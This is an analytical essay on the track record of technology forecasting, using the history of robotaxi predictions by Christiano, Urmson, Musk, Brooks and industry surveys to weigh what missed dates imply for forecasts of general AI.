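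Much of the gap probably comes from what Kott and Perconti counted as success. Their rule rated a forecast entirely true if, by 2020, the technology was on sale, in experimental use, or had passed its qualifying tests in any developed country. One forecast was that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout, and it received full marks in seven of the nine scores in their published extract. The American armed forces badly missed their 2015 target for unmanned ground combat vehicles. Both results are correct, because building a working scout robot is a much smaller achievement than converting an army's vehicles. Kott and Perconti also didn't penalize a forecast if the technology arrived ten years early, while Fye and colleagues counted that as a miss.

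In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright asked a panel of experts (eight, according to Open Philanthropy) to judge the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), and they rated fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, so the field can matter as much as the forecaster's skill.

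Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed these studies for a grant-making foundation and concluded that he could learn little from any of them. Many old forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how often a forecast must be right to count as reliable. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and few had reason to expect anyone to check their forecasts. He also paid the team behind the 2013 study to do another on long-range forecasts, and found that hard to learn from too.

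His most damaging complaint is that the studies usually lack a baseline. Anyone can score well by predicting easy things, so a success rate means little unless we know what a naive forecaster would have scored on the same questions. In one study that Kott and Perconti cite, forecasters in 1981 predicted which of 18 developments in mental health care would happen within 30 years, and got 13 (72%) right. But someone flipping a coin would do at least as well about one time in twenty, and someone who knew the field slightly would do so more often.

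The record for AI is even harder to score. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when machines would match people. Over a third of the forecasters chose a date 15 to 25 years after they wrote, and experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like predictions that had already failed. The predicted dates moved later as the years passed, which suggests that people were choosing a comfortable distance into the future. Most of the dates hadn't yet passed, though, so the pattern gives reason to distrust the method but doesn't prove that the later dates were wrong.

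### What a cost trend can predict

The best-tested forecasts from past data are about costs. Many technologies get cheaper by a roughly steady percentage each year. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) asked how far anyone can trust such a trend without knowing how the technology works.

They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + shock

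The drift μ is the average yearly change, and the shock is that year's luck. If a factory fire makes chips dear this year, next year's change starts from the higher cost and doesn't snap back to the old trend line. Luck therefore accumulates. To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond added τ times the average change over the last m years. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, the expected squared error is

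K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the last bracket comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m comes from a slight error in measuring the drift, which is repeated in every year of the forecast. With five yearly changes of data, the typical error is about 1.5K after one year, 7.7K after ten and 14K after twenty. With sixteen yearly changes, the twenty-year error falls to about 7K.

Farmer and Lafond then made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, each looking up to 20 years ahead from a past date and using only the data available then. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but they were larger, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the predicted spread of errors fitted well. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, progress was slightly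 slower than forecast.

Their example was solar panels, which cost 82 cents a watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year. By their figures, the middle forecast for 2030 was about 15 cents, with a 95% range from 2 cents to $1.13. They gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The typical error in a forecast that far ahead equals about ten years of average progress, so even with a steady trend, the date when panels will reach a given price is very uncertain. By late 2024, Chinese factories were selling panels for around 10 cents a watt, already below the middle forecast for 2030 but well inside the range.

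Jing Meng and colleagues, in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021), compared expert forecasts of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with forecasts from models based on past trends. The models came closer overall, but both methods underestimated progress in nearly every case. Experts can also overestimate progress for a long time. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

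*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from experience curves and from plain time trends missed in the same direction and by similar amounts in the vast majority of cases. An experience curve assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. It might be expected to forecast better than a time trend because workers learn by making units.

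None of this could have been used in 2016 to predict when robotaxis would arrive. Extrapolating a trend requires years of measurements of what matters, which for a driverless taxi is how often it fails. At that point, California had published only one round of reports on how often safety drivers took over, covering little more than a year. The formula needs more than three yearly changes to give any answer.

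### Paul Christiano's bets

In early 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride sharing would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. Enough people disagreed with him that he made about a dozen similar bets. In April 2016 he put the chance at 60%. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours on the subject, and he relied mainly on the general argument that seven years is a long time and people are too confident that today's limitations will last. He was in effect using a track record, and it made him more optimistic than the people around him.

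He lost. In July 2023 he thought only Phoenix clearly met the terms. Looking back, he judged he should have said 30% to 40% in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

The table gives Brier scores for his forecast and the two alternatives, taking the middle of his later range. Lower is better.

| Probability given in 2016 | Score, since it didn't happen | Score if it had happened | Average score if the true chance was 35% |
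|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 35% | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.29 |

Judged only by the result, 10% was by far the best forecast, but 0% would have scored even better, because any forecast that leans towards "no" looks good when the answer is no. The last column supports Christiano's judgement. If the true chance was 35%, then 60% and 10% were equally bad forecasts, because each was 25 points off.

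Nobody can observe the true chance, and one outcome is only weak evidence of it. Suppose an onlooker in 2016 thought the three probabilities, 60%, 35% and 10%, were equally likely to be right. After the failure, she should change their chances of being right to 21%, 33% and 46% respectively. This would move her towards the sceptics, but she couldn't rule anyone out. The dozen bets don't help her, since they all depended on nearly the same event.

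She can learn something from the date of arrival that she can't learn from the missed deadline. As a rough illustration, assume that the chance of reaching ten cities was the same in every year from April 2016. A 60% chance by July 2023 then means a median wait of about 5.5 years, and a 35% chance means about 11.7 years. A 10% chance means a median wait of nearly 48 years, until late 2063. Much of the decline in Christiano's own confidence is consistent with this assumption. He said 50% to 60% in mid-2017 and under 50% by 2018, and the passing of time alone would have lowered his estimate from 60% to 53% by mid-2017 and to 47% by mid-2018.

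In a 2023 comment, Christiano gave a new median forecast of 2.5 years, or about the end of January 2026, until a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest American cities. (He first wrote two years, then changed it within a minute of posting to show how unstable the number was.) The launches went as follows.

| City | Company | When | Who could ride |
|---|---|---|---|
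| Phoenix | Waymo | 2020 in the suburbs, 2022 downtown | Anyone |
| San Francisco | Waymo | June 2024 | Anyone |
| Los Angeles | Waymo | November 2024 | Anyone |
| Austin | Waymo, through Uber | March 2025 | Anyone |
| Atlanta | Waymo, through Uber | June 2025 | Anyone |
| Las Vegas | Zoox | September 2025 | Anyone, free of charge |
| Miami | Waymo | January 2026 | People from a waiting list |
| Dallas, Houston and San Antonio | Waymo | February 2026 | Selected riders |

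If cities where Waymo had to invite riders count, the tenth city came about a month after his median. Orlando opened at the same time as the Texan cities, but it doesn't count because the population within its city limits is too small for the top 50. If a city counts only once anyone can ride, the date is later and depends on when each waiting list ended. In 2026, Christiano thought that a few cities still had lists and expected the tenth city to come several months after his median. He had said in 2023 that he would take the original bet again at even odds for July 2028, and he would have won that bet with about two years to spare.

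The tenth city therefore took nearly ten years from April 2016. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, the 60% and 35% forecasts make an arrival around then almost equally likely, and the 10% forecast makes it only a third to two-fifths as likely. So the 10% forecast, which scored best in 2023, looks the worst of the three by 2026. A constant chance is unrealistic, since nobody could have opened in ten cities in the summer of 2016, but the calculation shows how much the ranking of forecasts can depend on when someone checks.

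Christiano concluded that he should trust sceptical starting estimates more, but only a little, because a person who gives something a 60% chance should expect to be wrong often. He also thought robotaxis had spread faster than most technical people expected in 2016.

### Which past to compare with

Critics of the outside view say that a forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing the right reference class. Kahneman and Tversky saw this difficulty even with books, since a publisher could compare a new book with others by the same author, others on the same topic, or all hardback novels. A broad class includes many books unlike the new one, but narrowing it to similar books may leave only three cases.

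A simple rule shows how much this matters for robotaxis. The astrophysicist Richard Gott suggested that someone who knows only how long a thing has lasted should assume she is seeing it at a random point in its life. Applied to a wait that has already gone on for T years, this gives

chance that it ends within the next x years = x ÷ (T + x)

The rule still depends on the forecaster's opinion about when the wait began. Over the 7.25 years from April 2016 to July 2023, the chance of success for robotaxis was about 50% if the wait began with Google's project in 2009, 37% if it began with the desert race of 2004, and 20% if it began with Dickmanns's van in 1987. Each starting point is defensible, so a forecaster who wanted a high or a low number could have chosen the one that produced it.

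Defenders reply that she should use all three and treat the disagreement among them as part of her uncertainty. Their average is about 36%, which is within the range Christiano later thought reasonable, although anyone choosing starting points today already knows what happened. A stronger reply is that even a badly chosen class would have given her reason to avoid extreme forecasts. None of the three supports Zimmer's confidence that most Lyft rides would be driverless by 2021, or the belief that driverless cars were many decades away.

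The other serious objection is that the record is biased. People don't write down most forecasts, so whether past forecasts look too optimistic or too pessimistic depends on whose were recorded. Newspapers reported the dates given by Ford and Zimmer, but not the views of the people in technology companies and universities who told Christiano in 2016 that even odds were too generous, or of the three people he spoke to who worked on self-driving cars and thought his forecast crazy. Published dates therefore make the industry look more optimistic than it was. *Futurism's Track Record* describes a similar split over a longer period, in which educated opinion nearly always underestimated what would become feasible, while futurists judged feasibility better but were often too optimistic about dates.

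Researchers also filter the data themselves. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, which had been getting more expensive. That was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but they used the full history to decide which ones to drop. A forecaster in 1975 didn't have that history and so didn't know to exclude nuclear power.

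The bias does less harm when a forecaster compares similar predictions. To judge a chief executive's announced date, she can use other announced dates as her reference class, because the same pressures produced them all. They would mislead her only if she used them to judge what engineers privately believed or how forecasters in general perform.

A better record would require someone to collect forecasts in advance, with probabilities and a plan to score them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected such forecasts from political experts, on questions up to 25 years ahead, and Muehlhauser reported that the last of them would come due by 2026. But Tetlock's questions were about elections, economic growth, military spending and weapons, not about when a machine will work.

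## Whether hands-on experience made the forecasts better

A few people gave dates for self-driving cars more than once, and one series of surveys collected such dates repeatedly. These forecasts allow a rough test of the view that people learn how hard a technology is by building it. The test is rough because nobody asked robotaxi engineers to give probabilities for specific dates, as Tetlock asked political experts to do. If the view is right, the builders should have forecast better than outsiders, and their dates should have moved less as they learned more.

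### How to measure a slipping date

The slip ratio is how far a forecast date moves for each year that passes:

slip ratio = (later forecast date − earlier forecast date) ÷ (time between the two forecasts)

Anyone can calculate this ratio from two dated forecasts, though it isn't a standard statistic. Suppose an engineer said in 2016 that the cars would arrive in 2020, and in 2018 that they would arrive in 2022. Her date moved two years in two years, so the ratio is 1 and the predicted wait is still four years. A ratio of 0 would mean that she kept to her date, and a ratio above 1 would mean that the predicted wait had grown. Klein's measure of error requires a finish date, but this ratio also works for projects that never finish.

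The ratio gives a crude way to correct a forecast. If dates keep slipping at a ratio s, the promised wait shrinks by only 1 − s each year, so

real wait = promised wait ÷ (1 − s)

A technology promised in two years takes four years to arrive if s is 0.5 and 20 years if s is 0.9. If s is 1, it never arrives.

A low ratio doesn't prove that a forecaster knows much. Ford moved its date by only one year between August 2016 and the spring of 2020, a ratio of about 0.3, but it shut down the project two and a half years later.

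### Chris Urmson's two forecasts

Few people had more experience of self-driving cars than Chris Urmson, who led Google's project. In his 2015 talk *How a driverless car sees the road*, he said that his elder son would be able to get a driving licence in four and a half years and that his team was committed to making sure he didn't. MyJoyOnline's *google wants self drive cars by 2020* put a date in the headline, but Urmson had announced a goal without saying how likely his team was to reach it.

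Four years later, Urmson was running Aurora, a company that develops self-driving systems. Brooks (2019), in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, repeated a quotation from the website The Ringer in which Urmson expected driverless cars to join the roads slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years". If both statements are about the same event, his date moved from 2019 to between 2049 and 2069, a slip ratio of 7.5 to 12.5. Brooks took the new forecast as a sign of how hard the problem was, because Urmson had worked on it for over ten years.

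The two statements are about different events, however. A reader of Brooks's blog replied with longer quotations, in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and a gradual spread over the following decades. According to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, Urmson told the online magazine Slate in June 2019 that he expected a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles within five years, driverless cars in a handful of cities in five to ten years, and driverless cars everywhere in 30 to 50. A teenager in one of those first cities might manage without a licence, so it is fairer to compare 2019 with the range from 2024 to 2029. That gives a slip ratio of 1.25 to 2.5, which is still poor.

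His 2019 forecast has held up much better than his 2015 goal. When California's regulators voted in August 2023 to let robotaxis expand in San Francisco, Waymo had about 200 cars there and Cruise had 300 across three cities, according to *Beyond the hype*. Together they had already reached the few hundred vehicles he forecast, ten months before his deadline. Robotaxis reached a handful of American cities in 2024 and 2025, near the start of his range. This is the best individual case for the view that hands-on experience improves forecasts, though his ranges were wide enough to be fairly easy to hit.

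Urmson didn't improve steadily, either. The same reader quoted a March 2018 interview in which he said Aurora's partners wanted tens of thousands of vehicles by 2020 or 2021. In March 2019 he expected tens of thousands within five years. By June he told Slate he expected a few thousand at most over the same five years, a cut of about a factor of ten. The slip ratio doesn't capture this kind of revision, in which a forecaster keeps the date but lowers the number.

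### Elon Musk's dates

The first four rows below come from the Ringer article as Brooks quoted it. The fifth comes from Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, and the last comes from press reports of Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026.

| When Musk spoke | What he expected | By when | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | "Complete autonomy" for Teslas | 2017 | Not yet |
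| 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | It still hadn't by May 2019 |
| 2017 | People can safely sleep in their Teslas | About 2019 | Owners still have to watch the road |
| April 2019 | A million cars that nobody needs to watch | 2020 | Owners still have to watch the road |
| October 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin | End of 2025 | In November he spoke of doubling the fleet, to about 60 |
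| December 2026 | Software to stop privately owned Cybercabs getting stuck | A week or two | Too early to say |

Between 2015 and 2019, Musk's date for full autonomy moved from 2017 to 2020, a slip ratio of 0.75. In April 2019, the promised wait was about 20 months. Someone who corrected for the earlier slip would have expected a wait of 20 ÷ 0.25, or 80 months, which ended in December 2025 and was still too short.

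His promises have narrowed from every Tesla to 500 taxis in one city, and then to one piece of software, so a slip ratio calculated across the whole table would be meaningless.

Tesla gained plenty of experience over these years, but nearly all of it came from cars with a person ready to take over. Waymo's recent promises have been far more reliable. It said it would add Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and it did. It promised five more cities for 2026 and had riders in all of them by February. Brooks, who is usually hard on robotaxi companies, cited Waymo's "track record of meeting their promises" when he said it would probably reach those five.

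Waymo's record improved after it began carrying the public without drivers. It had badly missed its deadline in 2018, when all its passengers still rode with an employee. The improvement fits the view that hands-on experience makes forecasts better, but the later promises were also easier to keep, because in 2025 Waymo had to open more cities with a car that already ran alone, while in 2018 it still had to make the car safe enough to do so.

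### Rodney Brooks marks his own work

Brooks had worked in artificial intelligence and robotics for 42 years when he published his dated predictions in January 2018. He had helped to put millions of robots into homes and factories, but he hadn't built self-driving cars. He judged each technology by how far it had already come. He put it a very long way off if nobody had shown it working in a laboratory, and a long way off if it existed only in prototypes. He expected fairly quick progress only where people already used some version of it at scale. This method is close to starting from a track record, so his hands-on experience can't account for all of his successes.

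His main predictions about driverless taxis in the United States, with one about the streets they would use, have turned out as follows.

| Prediction | No earlier than | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A taxi service in a major city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours | 2022 | Held: Cruise began charging in San Francisco in June 2022 |
| Such services in ten major cities | 2025 | Held: the tenth city came in early 2026 at the soonest |
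| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Likely to hold: Waymo was in 15 metropolitan areas in November |
| A taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere within its area | 2032 | Overtaken in June 2024, unless Waymo doesn't count |
| A major city bans human drivers and parking from a sizeable area | 2027, but by 2031 | The early limit looks safe; the deadline doesn't |

(Brooks's 2026 tables print 2021 in the first row, although he writes that he hasn't changed the original text. The prediction holds with either year unless the Phoenix suburbs count as a major city, because Waymo opened there in October 2020.)

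A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event comes too soon, so Brooks's predictions of this kind could not be marked wrong for being too optimistic. For example, he predicted that electric cars would make up 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share was under 8.5% in 2025, so the prediction will almost certainly count as correct, although Brooks calls it "probably wildly optimistic". A car maker that had planned its factories for a 30% share in 2027 would have lost a lot of money.

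A "no earlier than" prediction is riskier the later its date, because the event has more time to happen first. Brooks's riskiest prediction about taxis was the one for 2032, and that is the one that now looks doubtful. His self-driving list set only one deadline, for the ban on human drivers. He wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) that this prediction was "in grave danger" because hardly any city had considered such a ban.

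#### Whether remote help disqualifies Waymo

Brooks accepts that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels" like the taxi service he had predicted would arrive no earlier than 2032. He argues that it still falls short of what companies had promised because it depends on human help. He says Waymo relies on three groups: agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dark traffic signal or turn the other way, and gig workers who go out to shut car doors. He contrasts this with warehouse robots from his own company, Robust AI, which run without remote operators.

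Brooks described an encounter outside his house in November 2025, when an empty Waymo car tried to squeeze past a delivery driver who was unloading a nine-foot pallet from a truck. Brooks had to walk at the car three times to make it back up. It eventually turned round and left, and he inferred that a person had helped it. He thought any human driver would have understood the situation and turned round much sooner.

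This is a fair complaint about how well the car drives, but a weak reason to say the predicted event hasn't happened. Under SAE's definitions, a Level 4 car that gets remote advice is still Level 4. Brooks's own test for a "truly autonomous" taxi, from May 2019, required that the car have no safety driver, that the public choose the destination and pay, and that the streets be open to ordinary traffic. Waymo meets all three conditions, and the test had no condition about remote staff.

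He has also written that the cars are believed to need help every few miles. In the California filings for the third quarter of 2026, Waymo reported helping stopped cars about once every 200 miles. That figure would leave out any advice the cars received while moving, so it doesn't fully refute him.

In August 2026 Brooks decided to let services with remote staff count towards his prediction about 50 cities, which made that prediction easier to prove wrong. If he applied the same rule to his 2032 prediction, that one would be wrong by about seven and a half years. His better defence is that Waymo's pick-up and drop-off points aren't quite "arbitrary". After taking two dozen Waymo rides in 2025, he complained that the app chose where to collect him and rarely dropped him at his door. Even so, most people would already call the service a taxi.

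Brooks also seems to have underrated Tesla. On 1 January 2026 he wrote that its taxis without a steering wheel were "years away from any realistic deployment" and that only Waymo and Zoox mattered in the United States. By September, Tesla was charging for rides in such cars in Austin. Brooks could still be right that Tesla won't build a lasting business, but his long experience made him too pessimistic about the date.

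### What the industry said in surveys

McKinsey surveyed industry decision-makers in 2021, 2023 and 2025. *What's next for autonomous vehicles?* reported that most respondents in 2021 expected the first Level 4 uses by 2024 or 2025. *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* reported that by the summer of 2023 the expected dates had moved two to three years later on average. The dates slipped that far in about two years, a slip ratio of between 1 and 1.5, so on average the industry thought self-driving cars were at least as far away as before.

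McKinsey's *Where to next?* covers the third survey and gives these dates. About 18 months separate the two surveys.

| Level 4 use | Date in the 2023 survey | Date in the 2025 survey | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis at large scale worldwide | 2029 | 2030 | 0.7 |
| Private cars that drive themselves in cities | 2030 | 2032 | 1.3 |
| Fully autonomous trucks | 2031 | 2032 | 0.7 |

The ratios look a little better than in the earlier period, but they depend on dates rounded to whole years. McKinsey's article on the 2023 survey gave 2030 for robotaxis, not 2029. If 2030 is right, the forecast date didn't slip, and robotaxis should reach large scale that year. If 2029 is right, the correction formula lengthens the forecast wait from five years to 15, which puts large-scale robotaxis in about 2040.

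The cost estimates support the experience view more clearly. Between 2021 and 2023, respondents roughly doubled their estimate of the cost of bringing a robotaxi to market. Between 2023 and 2025, they raised it only slightly, but raised their estimates for autonomous trucks by 50% to 60%. According to McKinsey, this was because companies were already expanding robotaxi services and knew better what the work involved, while trucks were further from that stage.

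The surveys are a limited test of learning, because McKinsey doesn't report asking the same people each time and a company that has closed can't answer the next survey. The results also go out of date quickly. Washinmura's *Autonomous Driving* (2026) relayed McKinsey's announcement of the third survey in June 2026, but the 91 respondents had answered in January 2025, before Waymo's weekly rides had reached half their March 2026 level.

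Christiano, an outsider, did no worse than the industry by this measure. His 60% forecast, made in 2016, implied a median date of late 2021 if the chance of arrival was the same every year. In 2023 he moved the median to about January 2026, which gives a slip ratio of 0.6.

Duboz, Raileanu and colleagues (2025), a European Commission team, reviewed published forecasts from 28 sources, including academic papers, institutional reports and press articles, in *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe*. They found that studies from before 2019 were more optimistic about Levels 4 and 5 than later ones. Two of the optimistic studies, from 2015 and 2018, predicted Level 4 vehicles by 2025. Several of the sceptical forecasts rated Level 5 as unlikely before 2050.

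That pattern suggests learning, but some of it would appear even if nobody had learned anything. Nobody writing in 2022 could predict that cars would arrive in 2020, so the dates in later studies have to be later. A forecast described as optimistic can also be right. The forecast of Level 4 by 2025 was correct for taxis in the United States and China, though not for the private cars in Europe that interested Duboz and colleagues.

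The team also interviewed seven people who worked in the field, mostly at companies developing the technology. This small group was more cautious than the literature. Five of them thought Level 5 still wouldn't be available in 2050, so the team moved its central date for it from 2040 to 2045.

### Whether the dates were ever sincere

This assumes that people believed the dates they gave, and they may not have. Chief executives can attract investors and engineers by naming an early date, and may lose them to a competitor if they admit the wait will be long. If the public dates were advertising, the fact that they were missed isn't evidence of how well experienced people can forecast.

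Some evidence from inside the companies supports this. Efrati (2018), in *Inside Cruise's Bumpy Ride*, reported that Cruise's test cars in San Francisco were still having accidents, or near-accidents in which a person had to grab the wheel. Someone with direct knowledge of the technology thought wide use in major cities was probably a decade away, while GM was promising a robotaxi service for 2019. The decade isn't over until 2028, but the anonymous estimate already looks much better than GM's.

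Christiano also found engineers more doubtful than their employers. In *self driving car bets* (2023), he called the people he consulted "very skeptical", but only three of them worked on self-driving cars, and he did not choose them at random. Even a random sample of three would consist entirely of sceptics one time in eight if half of all such engineers were sceptics, so his sample is compatible with an evenly divided industry.

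The sceptics were right about July 2023, but the tenth city came only about two and a half years after that deadline, so those who thought his forecast crazy now look less wise. Christiano's conversations don't show that any executive was lying, because the engineers and the executives were different people. The engineers may simply have known more, as the experience view predicts.

Start-ups were more optimistic than established companies in McKinsey's 2021 survey. An earlier review that Duboz and colleagues cite found companies and investors more optimistic than public bodies and researchers. Start-ups depend most on investors, so their optimism fits the incentive explanation. But people who expect a technology soon are also more likely to found a company to build it, and they would believe the early dates they give.

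Incentives alone don't easily explain the results of McKinsey's surveys. McKinsey published averages and percentages, so a respondent gained little by exaggerating, yet the predicted dates slipped by two to three years between 2021 and 2023. The companies also spent heavily based on their own forecasts. Waymo, for example, reserved tens of thousands of minivans. This spending is weaker evidence that executives believed the forecasts than if they had spent their own money, because most of it was shareholders' money.

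Andrej Karpathy was optimistic about self-driving before he had a job in the industry to protect. In a talk reported in Electrek's *Tesla's former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved* (2025), he said a ride in Palo Alto in 2013, four years before he joined Tesla, had convinced him that self-driving was "imminent".

Incentives probably explain why the boldest dates, such as Zimmer's and Musk's, reached the newspapers, and why companies kept repeating dates after their engineers began to doubt them. But many people with little to gain believed similar dates, which incentives don't explain.

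### An outsider's account of his mistake

The Australian economist John Quiggin was one of those people. He had written enthusiastically about self-driving cars on the group blog Crooked Timber, and many readers told him he was too early. In *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* (John Q, 2021), he accepted that they had been right and tried to work out where he went wrong.

His first mistake came from an argument he had made for years and still thought sound. Computing and communications were advancing very fast, while transport had hardly changed. When cars drove themselves across a desert, he took this as a sign that computing had finally reached transport. He later realised the desert trials had solved "only the easiest part of the problem".

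He also wanted self-driving cars to arrive. He had never much liked driving, he was approaching the age at which many people have to give it up, and he liked the idea of getting bad drivers to stop driving. Once he had taken a public position, he defended it. He thinks that stubbornness is useful on a blog, where strong arguments get properly tested and little depends on the result, but that it can leave a writer "obstinately wrong".

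Quiggin had no investors to please, so incentives can't directly explain his error, though he may have picked up some of his optimism from companies that had them. His lack of experience explains part of it, since an engineer who had worked on the desert cars would have known how much the organisers had left out. But the car makers employed such engineers and still made much the same mistake.

One of Quiggin's readers thought he had seen computers get better at recognising speech and images but hadn't noticed how much effort people had put into finding problems that suited machine learning. Other readers were too pessimistic. One wrote in December 2021 that the current kind of AI was "a crock" and would continue to prevent self-driving cars. Waymo had by then been carrying members of the public in driverless cars for more than a year.

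### What evidence would settle it

To separate the effects of experience from those of incentives, a researcher would need private probability estimates from the same people before and after they gained experience. She could ask engineers in their first week at a robotaxi company how likely certain services are to open within two, five and ten years, then ask similar questions every year. She would keep the answers sealed from investors and managers.

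She would also have to question similar engineers who took jobs elsewhere, because everyone learns something from the news. Using Brier scores, where lower is better,

effect of experience = (builders' first score − builders' later score) − (others' first score − others' later score)

Suppose the builders improve from 0.30 to 0.18 and the others from 0.30 to 0.24. The builders improved by 0.12, but the others improved by 0.06 without building anything, so experience accounts for only the remaining 0.06. The early and late questions would have to be about events equally far in the future, since a service due next year is easier to predict than one due in five years. She would also need to keep following the people who quit, or she would be left mostly with the optimists.

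Asking even a thousand engineers about one event wouldn't give her enough evidence, for the same reason that Christiano's dozen bets amounted to little more than one bet. She would need to ask about many separate events, such as the first winter service in a snowy city, the first airport run, or the first year without a recall.

GM's or Ford's old files might offer a quicker substitute, if either company ever opened them. An internal schedule from 2017 would at least show what managers told one another, rather than what they told investors. But a historian would still have to work out which dates anyone believed and which were only targets.

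## What the self-driving case says about forecasts of general AI

Many people study the robotaxi forecasts to judge forecasts of general AI, which is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Car makers with thousands of engineers were wrong by years about when a machine could do one task, driving. Some people at AI companies now expect general AI within a few years. If the two problems are alike, the car makers' error is a good reason to distrust the newer forecasts.

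### Driving as the easier problem

In May 2019 Brooks gave the most direct argument for drawing a strong lesson from self-driving cars. He argued that a machine with human-level intelligence ought to be able to drive, since most adults can learn to, but a machine that drives needn't be able to do anything else. General AI should therefore be at least as hard as driving, and Brooks thought it was much harder. Urmson had just said that driverless cars would join the roads over the next 30 to 50 years, so Brooks concluded that general AI would arrive in 2049 at the earliest. He was answering optimists such as the 37% of respondents at a 2018 conference who expected human-level AI within five to ten years. In a survey of 18 people for a book by Martin Ford, the average date given for human-level AI was 2099. Brooks had answered 2200 and soon wished he had said 2300.

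If general AI includes driving, then driverless cars can't come later than general AI, so a forecast for driverless cars sets an earliest date for general AI. The same reasoning also works in reverse. Someone with good evidence that general AI will arrive in 2035 should conclude that machines will be able to drive by then. Brooks got a late date for AI by trusting Urmson's forecast more than the AI researchers' forecasts. Urmson was also describing how slowly driverless cars would spread everywhere, which depends partly on factories and on how long people keep their old cars. Applying Brooks's bound today requires using Level 5, which no company has reached.

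The journalist Lee (2025), in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, compared the mood of the two industries rather than their tasks, writing that the AI industry in January 2025 felt much like the self-driving industry in 2018. He had started covering self-driving cars more thoroughly in 2017 because he thought the industry would soon do business on a large scale, and Waymo's order for up to 62,000 minivans had excited him. His argument relies on the track record of confident insiders, who had recently been wrong about self-driving cars. But robotaxi companies had almost no paying passengers in 2018, while OpenAI and Anthropic together were already taking in about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

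In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that he expected a long gap between demonstration and product wherever mistakes have serious consequences, and that it would take about a decade before people could use AI agents like employees or interns. Demonstrations don't impress him, especially ones the audience can't try. He also expected AI to face disputes over law and insurance, and to have its own equivalents of people disabling self-driving cars with traffic cones and of hidden remote workers helping the cars. He thought software engineering was in one respect harder than driving, because it covers many more kinds of task.

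### Driving as the odd one out

Christiano drew a much weaker lesson after he lost his bets in 2023. He pointed out that driving is unusual even among human jobs, because most of it is easy and success depends on not failing in the few hard moments. A software engineer can test her work and revise it, and the exceptional moments in her job more often let her do something clever than put someone's life at risk. He also doubted that driving is easier than engineering or science, citing Moravec's paradox.

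He accepted part of Karpathy's case, agreeing that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" was wider than he had guessed from outside the industry, and that he had made the same mistake about other kinds of machine learning. Still, he saw about a 30% chance of transformative AI by July 2033, which he defined as systems with as much economic effect as cheap simulations of any human expert. The AI researchers he most respected thought this estimate was too low, whereas people who worked on self-driving cars had thought 30% by 2023 was too high for that technology.

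One case should change anyone's expectations only slightly. Suppose a reader finds two theories equally likely. On the first, technical optimists' forecasts of this kind come true 50% of the time, and on the second, 20%. She therefore gives the next such forecast a 35% chance. If that forecast fails, she should put the first theory at 38% and the second at 62%, which lowers the chance for the following forecast only to 32%. She would need several independent failures to become a firm sceptic, and the many missed robotaxi dates are closer to one independent failure than to ten.

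Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2023 that general AI might even be easier than self-driving cars. He considered which would come first, a program that could replace any remote worker and beat the best humans at every important remote task, or robotaxis giving a million fairly normal rides a day with nobody watching and ready to take over. Remote work excludes driving, so Brooks's lower bound doesn't apply to this version of general AI. Kokotajlo thought the program was more likely to come first because it can use bigger computers, it can make some mistakes without failing, and AI can help build it. He admitted that a remote worker needs far more skills than a driver, and that a few of those skills might be harder than any that driving requires.

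Nobody has won the race yet. Waymo's last published figure and Baidu's from October 2025 add up to about 107,000 rides a day, a little over a tenth of the target of one million. Waymo's rides doubled in the eleven months to March 2026. If the combined total doubled every eleven months, it would reach the target in early 2029.

### What a mistake costs

Karpathy and his critics disagree most sharply about how much harm errors do. Patel put to him the usual objection that a human driver makes a mistake only about once every seven years, and that a coding agent held to the same standard would be very hard to release. But Patel also noted that agents produce work much faster than people. A company that runs 1,000 agents, each at the pace of one programmer, gets seven years' work in about two and a half days. If one mistake in every seven years of work exposes customers' data, that company would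 expose data two or three times a week.

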